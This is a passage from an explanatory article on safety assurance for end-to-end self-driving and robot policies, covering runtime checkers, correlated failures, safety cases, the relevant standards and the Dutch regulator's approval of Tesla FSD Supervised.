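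The paper's formulas show how much this could matter. Suppose both functions have failed, and the lane error alone has a 20% chance of causing an accident. The obstacle error has a 50% chance of causing one if nothing corrects it, and the lane error has a 50% chance of misleading the checker. The chance of an accident is then 60% without a checker, 20% with Perception Simplex and 40% with Synergistic Simplex. Bansal and colleagues accept the extra risk of Synergistic Simplex in exchange for fewer stops, and neither design's guarantees cover such double failures.

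### Speed, separation and force limits for robots

Factories have used simple checks on robots for much longer, and some of them require very little perception. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, sets out a separation rule and a contact rule. Under the separation rule, the robot must be able to stop before a person reaches it. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

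*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *d*ₛ + *C*

where *v*ₕ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed, *t*ᵣ the system's reaction time, *t*ₛ the robot's stopping time and *d*ₛ its stopping distance. *C* allows for measurement errors and for how far someone can reach past the sensor before it reacts.

A person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot arm moving at 0.5 metres per second. If the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.1 seconds to stop, travelling 2.5 centimetres as it stops, the required distance between them is about 60 centimetres, including an allowance of 20 centimetres. A laser scanner can enforce this distance without distinguishing a person from a trolley.

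The contact rule allows the robot to touch people but limits the force and pressure of the contact, with lower limits for sensitive parts of the body such as the face. Engineers can enforce it by restricting the arm's speed and measuring the torque at its joints, so the checker doesn't need to detect the person. Both rules work equally well whether the arm runs a hand-written program or a VLA.

However, the safe force depends on what the robot is holding. An arm that stays within the limit for a padded gripper can still cause a serious injury with a kitchen knife. A fixed factory cell may handle one known part all day, but a general-purpose robot might pick up a sponge and then a knife. To choose the right limit, the general-purpose robot's checker would have to recognise the object, which again requires perception.

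### Waymo's validation layer and NVIDIA's second stack

An onboard validation layer checks every path that Waymo's driving model proposes. In its 2026 account, Waymo calls this layer independent but also "AI-based". The layer uses techniques that include reinforcement learning to compare each path with physical limits and traffic laws, and it blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

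This differs from Simplex, in which the trusted part is simple enough to verify. Engineers can easily verify a fixed limit on braking or cornering. But if a neural network judges whether a path risks a collision, they can only measure its error rate on samples, as they do for the driving model. Waymo doesn't explain which parts of the layer are fixed rules and which are learned.

It is also unclear how independent the validation layer is. In December 2025, Waymo gave safety validation during driving as one reason for keeping explicit objects. It also wrote that the part of the model that generates the car's path produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies mainly on these outputs, it depends on the same sensor encoder as the planner, so both could miss the same pedestrian. Waymo could give the validation layer a separate detector, but neither account mentions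 one.

NVIDIA's dual stack pairs an end-to-end driving system, built around Alpamayo, with a complete conventional one as the fallback. In a January 2026 keynote, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, chief executive Jensen Huang said that "nobody knows until you drive it forever" whether the end-to-end system is perfectly safe. NVIDIA therefore spent six or seven years building the conventional system, which engineers can fully trace and which the company describes as a "safety-certified perception and planning stack".

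The evaluator that switches between the two systems relies on confidence, so it has the same weakness as learned failure alarms. A policy's confidence may stay high even when it overlooks a pedestrian. The evaluator could catch this error by comparing Alpamayo's path with the objects the conventional system has detected, but Huang didn't say whether it does.

Choosing a fallback is also difficult because the policy is most likely to be unsure in unusual scenes, which hand-written rules often handle badly. Giving the conventional system control is clearly useful if it only has to slow down or stop, but less so if it has to get through a flooded street or follow a police officer's hand signals.

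Mercedes-Benz's CLA uses the two systems for driver assistance, according to NVIDIA, so a human driver still supervises both. For robotaxis, NVIDIA promises in *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* to combine Alpamayo with "independent safety checks" but gives no error rates for them.

### When the policy and the checker fail together

Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous action once in 10,000 hours, and the checker misses 1% of dangerous actions. If their failures are unrelated, a dangerous action gets through once in 1 million hours (10,000 × 100). Checkers are attractive because neither component has to be nearly that reliable by itself.

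Now suppose that a tenth of the situations that lead to dangerous proposals also blind the checker. Low sun might hide a pedestrian from both the policy's cameras and the checker's camera. If *r* is the rate of dangerous proposals, *m* the checker's usual miss rate and *c* the share of dangerous proposals that come with a blinded checker, then the rate of dangerous actions that get through is

*r* × (*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*)

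With *c* = 0.1, the rate is (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01)/10,000 per hour, or about one in 92,000 hours. This is 10.9 times the rate under independence, although the policy is no worse and the checker works just as well in the other nine-tenths of cases.

| Share of dangerous proposals that blind the checker | Checker's usual miss rate | Average time between dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
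| 0 | 1% | 1,000,000 hours |
| 1% | 1% | 503,000 hours |
| 10% | 1% | 92,000 hours |
| 10% | 0.1% | 99,000 hours |

The checker's usual miss rate is ten times lower in the last row than in the third, but the system is only about 8% better. Once most failures are ones the policy and checker share, making the checker different from the policy, for example by giving it another kind of sensor, helps much more than making it more accurate on ordinary scenes.

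Engineers can't easily measure *c*. By the rule of three, they would need to observe about 300 dangerous proposals without the checker failing on any of them to show with 95% confidence that *c* is below 1%. At one dangerous proposal per 10,000 hours, that would take 3 million hours of driving. Engineers can create dangerous situations in simulation, but the artificial fault in the Synergistic Simplex tests affected only the driving model, and a fault like that can't show what would disable both the model and the checker.

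The Mobileye proposal depends on the same assumption. Its researchers aim for one fatality per billion hours and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the sensing. They assume that at least two independent sensing subsystems can detect each object. If fog affects both, multiplying their separate failure rates gives far too low an estimate of how often they fail together.

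### Hazards that aren't about distance

A checker that tests distances and speeds can't detect a danger that depends on what something is. In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane, a path through the lane passes every geometric test. So does a path across wet concrete or along a lane into floodwater. A robot arm can put a plastic bowl on a hot stove without moving too fast, pressing too hard or coming near anyone.

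Engineers can add a rule for each hazard they think of, but the checker then needs to recognise fire, water or a hot stove. It gradually becomes a second learned perception system that is no easier to verify than the policy. A general model could judge the scene instead, though it might miss the same hazards as the policy if both learned from similar data.

### Unneeded stops

A strict checker stops the car when nothing is wrong, as Perception Simplex did on nine of ten routes. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that even correct interventions, called "proper responses" in RSS, can make the ride uncomfortable and increase fuel use.

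Unneeded stops can also cause crashes. Suppose the checker blocks a harmless action once every ten hours and the policy proposes a dangerous one every 10,000 hours. The checker then makes about 1,000 unneeded stops for each needed stop. If one in 1,000 unneeded stops leads to a rear-end collision, the checker causes roughly as many crashes as it prevents, although the crashes it causes may be less severe.

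Developers may respond by weakening the checker, as Uber did when it added the one-second pause before emergency braking. A barrier filter reduces the pressure to do so because a small correction to a harmless action does less harm than a full stop. However, *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that most such filters either leave an action unchanged or intervene fully.

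### Scenes with no safe fallback

Simplex depends on the simple controller always being able to keep the system safe. But a car on a motorway with other cars close on every side can do nothing to guarantee that none of them will hit it. The Mobileye researchers use this example to explain why RSS guarantees only that a car won't *cause* a crash. A car could avoid such positions altogether only by staying off motorways with more than two lanes.

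Stopping may be the wrong response even when it is possible. A car that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going. An arm that freezes while holding a pan of boiling water over someone's hand leaves that person in danger, and a walking robot that cuts power to its motors falls over.

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes fallbacks that aim to bring the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, such as a stop on the hard shoulder. Reaching the shoulder may require a lane change in heavy traffic, so the fallback needs perception and planning of its own. According to the review, the logic that hands control between redundant systems can itself fail, and research on safety algorithms pays too little attention to this.

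*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* restricts normal operation so that a fallback is always available. For a car, this could mean staying out of the fast lane when there is no gap to return through, or waiting before a level crossing until there is room on the far side. The checker then has to reject some actions that are harmless now but would leave the car without a fallback later. This requires predicting whether the traffic beyond the crossing will move, and that prediction can also be wrong.

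## Can a safety case be made for an end-to-end policy?

Developers already write safety cases for cars driven by end-to-end policies, and in April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's system for use under a driver's supervision. But some claims in a safety case no longer have direct evidence, so the argument has to rely more on the others.

### Two arguments for the same claim

Suppose a company wants to show that its driverless car is acceptably safe in one city, on roads with speed limits up to 50 km/h. Safety engineers usually set out the argument as a tree. They split the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that someone can check. For a modular car, the tree might look like this:

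- **The car is acceptably safe in this city**
  - The requirements cover the city's hazards (hazard analysis, local crash records)
  - Perception reports every pedestrian within 60 metres, to within 2 metres (recordings with marked positions)
  - The planner leaves room to stop for everyone on the object list (the braking proof)
  - The brakes and steering carry out the commands they receive (track tests)
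  - The parts work together (simulation and road tests of the whole car)
  - The car detects faults, and engineers can trace them (comparisons between sensors, logs)

For an end-to-end policy, the company could argue:

- **The car is acceptably safe in this city**
  - The requirements cover the city's hazards (hazard analysis, local crash records)
  - The training and test data represent the city (counts of streets, weather and rare events)
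  - The whole car drives safely (simulation, track and road tests)
  - A separate checker stops dangerous actions (a proof, tests of its sensors)
  - The brakes and steering carry out the commands they receive (track tests)
  - The company finds new faults before they do much harm (field monitoring, gradual release)

A modular car can also have the checker and field monitoring. The table shows what happens to each kind of evidence when nobody can read the quantities inside the policy.

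| Evidence | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes, steering, computer hardware | Unchanged | They work the same way whatever produces the commands |
| Independent checker | Unchanged if it has its own sensors | Its proof doesn't depend on the policy |
| Field monitoring | Weaker for diagnosis | Crashes are still countable, but harder to trace to a cause |
| Whole-car tests | Same result, but more depends on it | There is less component evidence to support it, and retraining puts it in doubt |
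| Data coverage | More depends on it | The data have to support the car's behaviour, not just a detector's error rate |
| Requirements | Weaker | Engineers can require the car to yield, but can't turn that into requirements on the network's layers |
| Perception accuracy | Lost, unless an auxiliary head restores part of it | There may be no reported position to compare with the true one |
| Room to stop | Lost for the policy | The braking proof needs a distance |

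The modular tree also has a weakness, because all six of its claims have to hold and doubts about them can add up. If reviewers have 2% doubt about each claim, their doubt about the main claim could be as high as 12%. There is a reasonable case for trusting tests of the whole car more than documentation, because the tests support the main claim directly and can expose problems that no component requirement mentions, such as the interaction between two features that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses.

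Whole-car tests need hundreds of millions of miles to cover rare crashes, and they make it harder to investigate a specific concern. If a reviewer of a modular car's safety case worries about pedestrians in dark coats, the company can run the car's detector on a few thousand night-time images of them. For an end-to-end car, the company has to stage or simulate complete encounters. A good result would cover only those encounters, because it might depend on the road layout or the car's speed as well as the coat.

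### A worked case from Wayve

Researchers at the University of Warwick and a safety engineer at Wayve worked through part of a safety case for AV2.0, Wayve's end-to-end driving system, in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025). They used a method called Assurance 2.0, whose main addition to older methods is the *defeater*, a written reason why a claim might be false. The company has to answer each defeater or openly accept the remaining risk.

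They start with the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe and replace it with a more testable one, that the vehicle meets all its requirements. This step needs a supporting claim that the requirements are complete and correct. They then divide the argument in three stages:

1. By phase: writing requirements, testing, and monitoring after release.
2. By activity within each phase, such as planning tests or handling incidents. There are 15 activities.
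3. By what each activity depends on: people, tools, methods, materials (which include datasets and documents) and the organisation around them. Each of these five gets one claim that it is suitable and another that someone has measured its quality.

That makes at least 150 (15 × 10) smaller arguments, which the researchers keep in spreadsheets. They published three groups of these arguments for AV2.0. The first covers the materials for the requirements phase, including a system for scoring how well the datasets suit the operational design domain. The second covers the testing staff. A résumé serves as evidence that the test manager is suitable, and a report checking qualifications and experience supports the résumé. The third covers methods used after release, such as monitoring the fleet and analysing incidents, with audit reports as evidence.

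This structure works for an end-to-end policy because it doesn't divide the driving software into parts. Chen and colleagues suggest it would also work for aircraft. That generality is also its main weakness, because a company could have qualified testers, complete change logs and clean audits for a car that doesn't stop for pedestrians. Evidence about the car's behaviour, such as test results from the testing phase, would appear elsewhere among the 150 arguments, but the paper doesn't present that part. The three published tables contain no defeaters. The researchers acknowledge that their quality checks are mostly qualitative and can't yet support arguments from complex evidence.

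The supporting claim about requirements is probably the hardest to defend. Tesla moved to end-to-end learning partly because its engineers couldn't write down when a car should cross into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. If a company can't specify good driving well enough to program it, the company will struggle to show that its list of requirements is complete. A modular car with a learned planner has the same problem.

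A defeater is easiest to understand with an example. Suppose the claim is that the car yields to people who step out from behind parked vehicles, and the evidence is 10,000 simulated encounters without a failure. A reviewer might raise these defeaters:

| Defeater | Possible answer | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated people all look alike | Repeat some encounters on a track with varied dummies | The dummies don't move like children |
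| None of them uses a wheelchair | Add wheelchair users | Some other group may be missing |
| The company has since retrained the policy | Run all 10,000 again | A rare new fault may not show up |
| The car may slow for the parked vans, not the people | Remove the people and compare | The test covers only these streets |

The first three defeaters apply almost equally to a modular car, but the last is much easier to answer for one because engineers can edit its object list.

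Even a carefully maintained list leaves some doubt about defeaters nobody has thought of. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse the causes of uncertainty in safety arguments for autonomous systems that use AI. They compare these arguments with those for conventional safety-critical systems and find gaps. They think several extensions to current methods, used together, "may go some way" to reducing the gaps. Their analysis covers AI-based systems in general, so keeping a modular design wouldn't remove the uncertainty.

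Other specialists avoided the problem by limiting what they would try to assure. The University of York's *Closing the gaps* (2022) considers machine learning only for specific tasks in a well-defined context and excludes end-to-end applications. Four years later, cars with end-to-end policies carry paying passengers, so safety engineers now have to address these policies.

### What the standards require

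The major standards mostly require a company to analyse hazards, justify its design and keep checking the result. None requires driving software to contain an object list or a separate planner. The table covers the main standards.

| Document | Applies to | What it means for the inside of a policy |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in vehicle electronics and software | Engineers trace safety requirements down to components, which is difficult when one network does everything |
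| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise when nothing has broken | Engineers look for weaknesses in sensing, decisions or specification, and for the conditions that trigger them |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Developers define the AI component's boundaries, check its data and monitor it in operation |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Automated driving without constant supervision | Developers combine the methods above and continue after release |
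| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Autonomous products without a supervising human | The company writes a safety case for independent assessment, with no required architecture |
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots | Protective functions such as stopping and speed limits must meet set levels of reliability |

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken camera cable. If the camera works and the network still overlooks a pedestrian in low sun, the hazard falls under ISO 21448. This distinction matters most here because the majority of the failures that worry people about end-to-end policies are of the second kind. Testing the whole car can reveal that low sun triggers the failure, but it is harder to explain whether the weakness lies in detection or in the decision, for the reasons the crash investigations showed.

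ISO/PAS 8800 was written to fill the gap that the other two standards leave for AI. Its requirements suit an end-to-end policy fairly well, because a company can treat the whole network as one AI component. But the larger the component, the less an inspector can learn from its inputs and outputs. An inspector can compare a detector's input images with the positions it outputs, but an end-to-end policy outputs only steering. Chen and colleagues note that developers of end-to-end systems can't rely on compliance with standards alone, because validated standards for technology this new don't yet exist.

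Under UL 4600, companies should also track *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds on the road. For a modular car, they can track one for almost every claim, such as how often the camera and lidar disagree about a pedestrian. For an end-to-end car, they can track behaviour, such as hard braking or checker interventions, but these indicators may reveal a problem only after the car has begun to drive badly.

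A United Nations working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026. Under the draft, the manufacturer submits a safety case and undergoes a safety management audit. Testing takes place on tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer reports on the system's performance after release. The draft therefore accepts the kinds of evidence in the end-to-end tree and doesn't require the system's internals to be readable.

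A safety case is easier to make for factory robots. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated the separation and contact rules described earlier for robots that work near people. An engineer can base most of the safety case on the protective functions that apply those rules. These functions run separately from the program that chooses the arm's movements, so replacing that program with a VLA changes little as long as a protective stop is safe and the risk assessment covers everything the arm might pick up. Such an assessment is much harder to achieve for a general-purpose robot than for a welding cell.

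### What the companies say

Waymo opposes relying on a single end-to-end network, arguing in its August 2026 blog post that this risks "black box failures". The post calls Waymo's own separate validation layer "non-negotiable" for driverless operation at scale. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not "meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". Neither the interview nor the blog post includes figures from those trials.

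Rare failures become frequent in a large fleet. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Waymo drives roughly 100 million miles every six months. A fault that causes one death per 100 million miles would kill about two people a year. In a fleet ten times larger, it would kill one about every 18 days. The company would need to find the cause quickly, and readable internals would help. But the larger fleet would also collect whole-system evidence ten times faster, which helps companies that rely on behaviour as evidence of safety. The disagreement is partly about how much a company has to know before it expands.

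General Motors takes a similar view. Agarwal (2026), GM's director of onboard autonomy, says in *Compound AI* that pure end-to-end systems are hard to validate because they have no clear component boundaries. He adds that guardrails make such a system safer but still leave it hard to inspect and validate, which is a stricter position than relying on a validation layer alone. GM trains a shared network end to end but also has it output tracked objects and a map. The path generator receives these outputs along with the network's hidden representation, and guardrails then check the path against physics, drivable space and safety margins.

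Agarwal expects this structure to allow tests of individual components and make it clearer what went wrong after a failure. It does allow component tests, but it is less certain to clarify failures, because the path generator can use the hidden representation and ignore the object list, as with the serial connections described earlier. The article describes an architecture and reports no test results.

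In 2017, Mobileye argued for a structured approach with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Its researchers combined this with independent sensing systems to avoid an infeasible amount of test driving.

Tesla's position is clearest from what it does. It judges its network by closed-loop driving, as Elluswamy described, and gives regulators and the public results for the whole system, including a claim that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. Wayve's position appears in the AV2.0 case, which bases its argument on data, tests, people and monitoring, and treats the network as a single item.

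Each company would benefit if regulators adopted its view:

- **Waymo** has the longest driverless record and already has a validation layer. As Axios points out, the standards it favours would raise the bar for newer rivals.
- **GM** plans to derive everything from basic driver assistance to driverless personal cars from one system, so evidence about shared components could serve many products.
- **Mobileye** sells driver-assistance technology to carmakers and would gain from rules based on its own formulas.
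- **Tesla** has sold large numbers of cars without lidar. A requirement for a separate checker with a different kind of sensor could exclude them from driverless use.
- **Wayve** licenses its software to several carmakers, and an argument that doesn't depend on particular sensors or modules is easier to transfer between vehicles.

These interests are a reason to give published results more weight than statements of principle, though they don't make any of the arguments wrong. None of the five has published a test comparing how many dangerous faults engineers find in the same car with and without readable internals.

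### The evidence Europe accepted from Tesla

Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards, whereas in the European Union an authority has to approve a vehicle first. Tesla applied to the Dutch authority, RDW, which approved FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of work. Part of the system falls under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. EU law has an exemption procedure for features that existing rules don't allow, and the applicant must show at least the same level of safety as the existing requirements provide, according to the Finnish authority Traficom (2026).

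According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own and spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with the system. The Next Web (2026) adds that Tesla completed 4,500 track tests and 13,000 ride-alongs and met more than 400 requirements.

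The main comparison was between test cars using FSD and recent Teslas without it. This is much better than comparing Teslas with all human drivers, because new cars have better brakes and crash protection whatever software they run. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla had also given Dutch and Swedish regulators its own published safety statistics, which independent researchers called misleading marketing. RDW says it didn't rely only on Tesla's information and that its data experts reviewed the company's analysis.

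Still, in its explanation, RDW gives no results from the comparison and doesn't say who drove the test cars. If trained testers drove the cars with FSD and ordinary owners drove the others, the testers' attention could explain some or all of any difference.

In its public explanations, RDW does not mention examining how the network reaches its decisions. The approval rests on whole-car tests, a driver who acts as the runtime check, and monitoring after release. RDW has increased the reporting frequency for this monitoring from yearly to monthly. This closely matches the end-to-end tree, except that the driver replaces the independent checker.

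The driver's role is central to the argument. RDW states that a car with the system "is not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but sensors check that their eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take over. In April, RDW wrote that this strict monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In its June explanation, RDW instead wrote "at least as safe as", a weaker claim but enough for the legal test. RDW doesn't explain why it changed the wording.

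By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents". If the authority would reliably hear about any relevant incident, the rule of three puts the rate below one per 8 million kilometres. That is useful evidence about common failures but says almost nothing about deaths. At the rate estimated earlier, one fatal crash per 662 million kilometres, the cars would have a 96% chance of driving 24 million kilometres without one. They also averaged only 600 kilometres each, so most drivers had little time to become complacent.

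### The objections

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, sent RDW nine questions six days after the approval. *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asked for public evidence that the system improves safety beyond what automatic emergency braking and other compulsory features already provide. It cited American research that found no convincing evidence of such a benefit from assisted driving. RDW's comparison could provide this evidence, because recent European Teslas have those features too, but only if RDW published the results.

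ETSC also asked about night driving, how the car judges whether a driver holding a phone can take over, and whether RDW had considered the US investigations into poor visibility and red lights. Another question was how RDW had assessed overreliance after weeks or months of use. None of the nine questions was about how the network makes decisions. For a supervised system, ETSC was more concerned about the driver and about access to the evidence.

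A safety case is supposed to let others challenge its argument, but only the regulator can do so for Tesla's Full Self-Driving in Europe. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) reports that regulators have withheld the safety data under pressure from the company. RDW says manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it, which limits what it can publish.

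Emails that Reuters obtained raise doubts about how hard RDW, the Dutch regulator, pressed Tesla. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) summarises the emails. Tesla disputed a €365,000 bill for the review and argued that its own test reports should be enough without an inspector present. RDW offered to watch some of the tests remotely. When Tesla resisted a meeting about software updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority didn't want to "dive too deep in technical details". The emails don't show that any test result was wrong, but evidence from whole-car tests is weakest for software updates.

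Other countries have largely relied on the Dutch work. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that by September, five had accepted the certificate without doing their own tests. Traficom is assessing the system for Finnish conditions, a sensible question about its operational design domain. *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that ETSC asked governments to wait for open discussion and safety evidence from Dutch roads. ETSC also wants independent crash investigations with published findings. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objects that a committee will decide behind closed doors and that Europe has no equivalent of the US crash investigator, the NTSB.

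One objection did lead to a change. Sweden had indicated that it might oppose the system over speed limits, according to ETSC. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce how far the car may exceed the limit from 50% to 10%. On a 50 km/h road, this lowered the highest permitted speed from 75 to 55 km/h. With the reaction time and brakes in the earlier example, that shortens the stopping distance from about 47 metres to 27. Regulators could negotiate this limit without understanding the network because they can measure speed without inspecting it. They have no similar setting for how reliably the car recognises a pedestrian.

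In Europe, the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026) reports that 12 of the 27 member states supported it by late November, three short of the number it needs. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says a vote is possible on 15 December.

### From supervised to driverless

A car's good safety record with a supervising driver doesn't show how safe it would be without one. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous error every 10,000 kilometres, and the driver fails to correct one error in 1,000. The car then crashes once every 10 million kilometres. Now suppose a better policy makes a dangerous error every 100,000 kilometres, but its driver has grown used to it and fails to correct one in 100. That car also crashes once every 10 million kilometres. The two crash records are identical, although without drivers the first car would crash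 ten times as often as the second.

The driver's miss rate can also rise after approval. Popa describes an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or distracted while the system drove. Some people defeat the cabin camera with sunglasses, doll heads or photographs of themselves. One owner who sleeps at the wheel said "the taboo has fallen away" as the system has improved. The videos don't measure how common this behaviour is, and the European version has its own software. But they show why a safety case that depends on the driver needs evidence of how drivers behave over many months.

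Driver interventions are more informative than crashes because each one may mark an error the policy would have made alone. Engineers need to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, and also count the errors that drivers cause by intervening when the car was about to act correctly.

A safety case for a driverless car must cover tasks that a supervised system can leave to the human. The car must recognise when it has left its operational design domain and reach a safe place. It must also deal with a police officer's instructions or a failed camera without handing over control. Waymo uses the term "false summit" for the approach of improving a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver. It says that supervised driving and simulation can hide situations that only driverless cars reveal. Waymo benefits commercially from this argument, but the calculation above supports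 the central point.

Someone has to approve the first driverless trip before any driverless mileage exists as evidence. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve criteria that the company applies before it makes major software updates, enters new cities or introduces new vehicles. The criteria combine test results with expert judgement, and internal safety committees decide whether the remaining risk meets targets set in advance. The stated goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", though Waymo acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show this.

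After deployment, the company compares its crash data with its predictions, which tests the safety argument as well as the car. If Waymo expected two injury crashes per million miles in a new city and recorded six, its prediction method would be in doubt even if human drivers there crashed more often. A developer of an end-to-end policy could make the same kind of prediction without inspecting the network's internals, and outsiders could check it if the developer published it before deployment.
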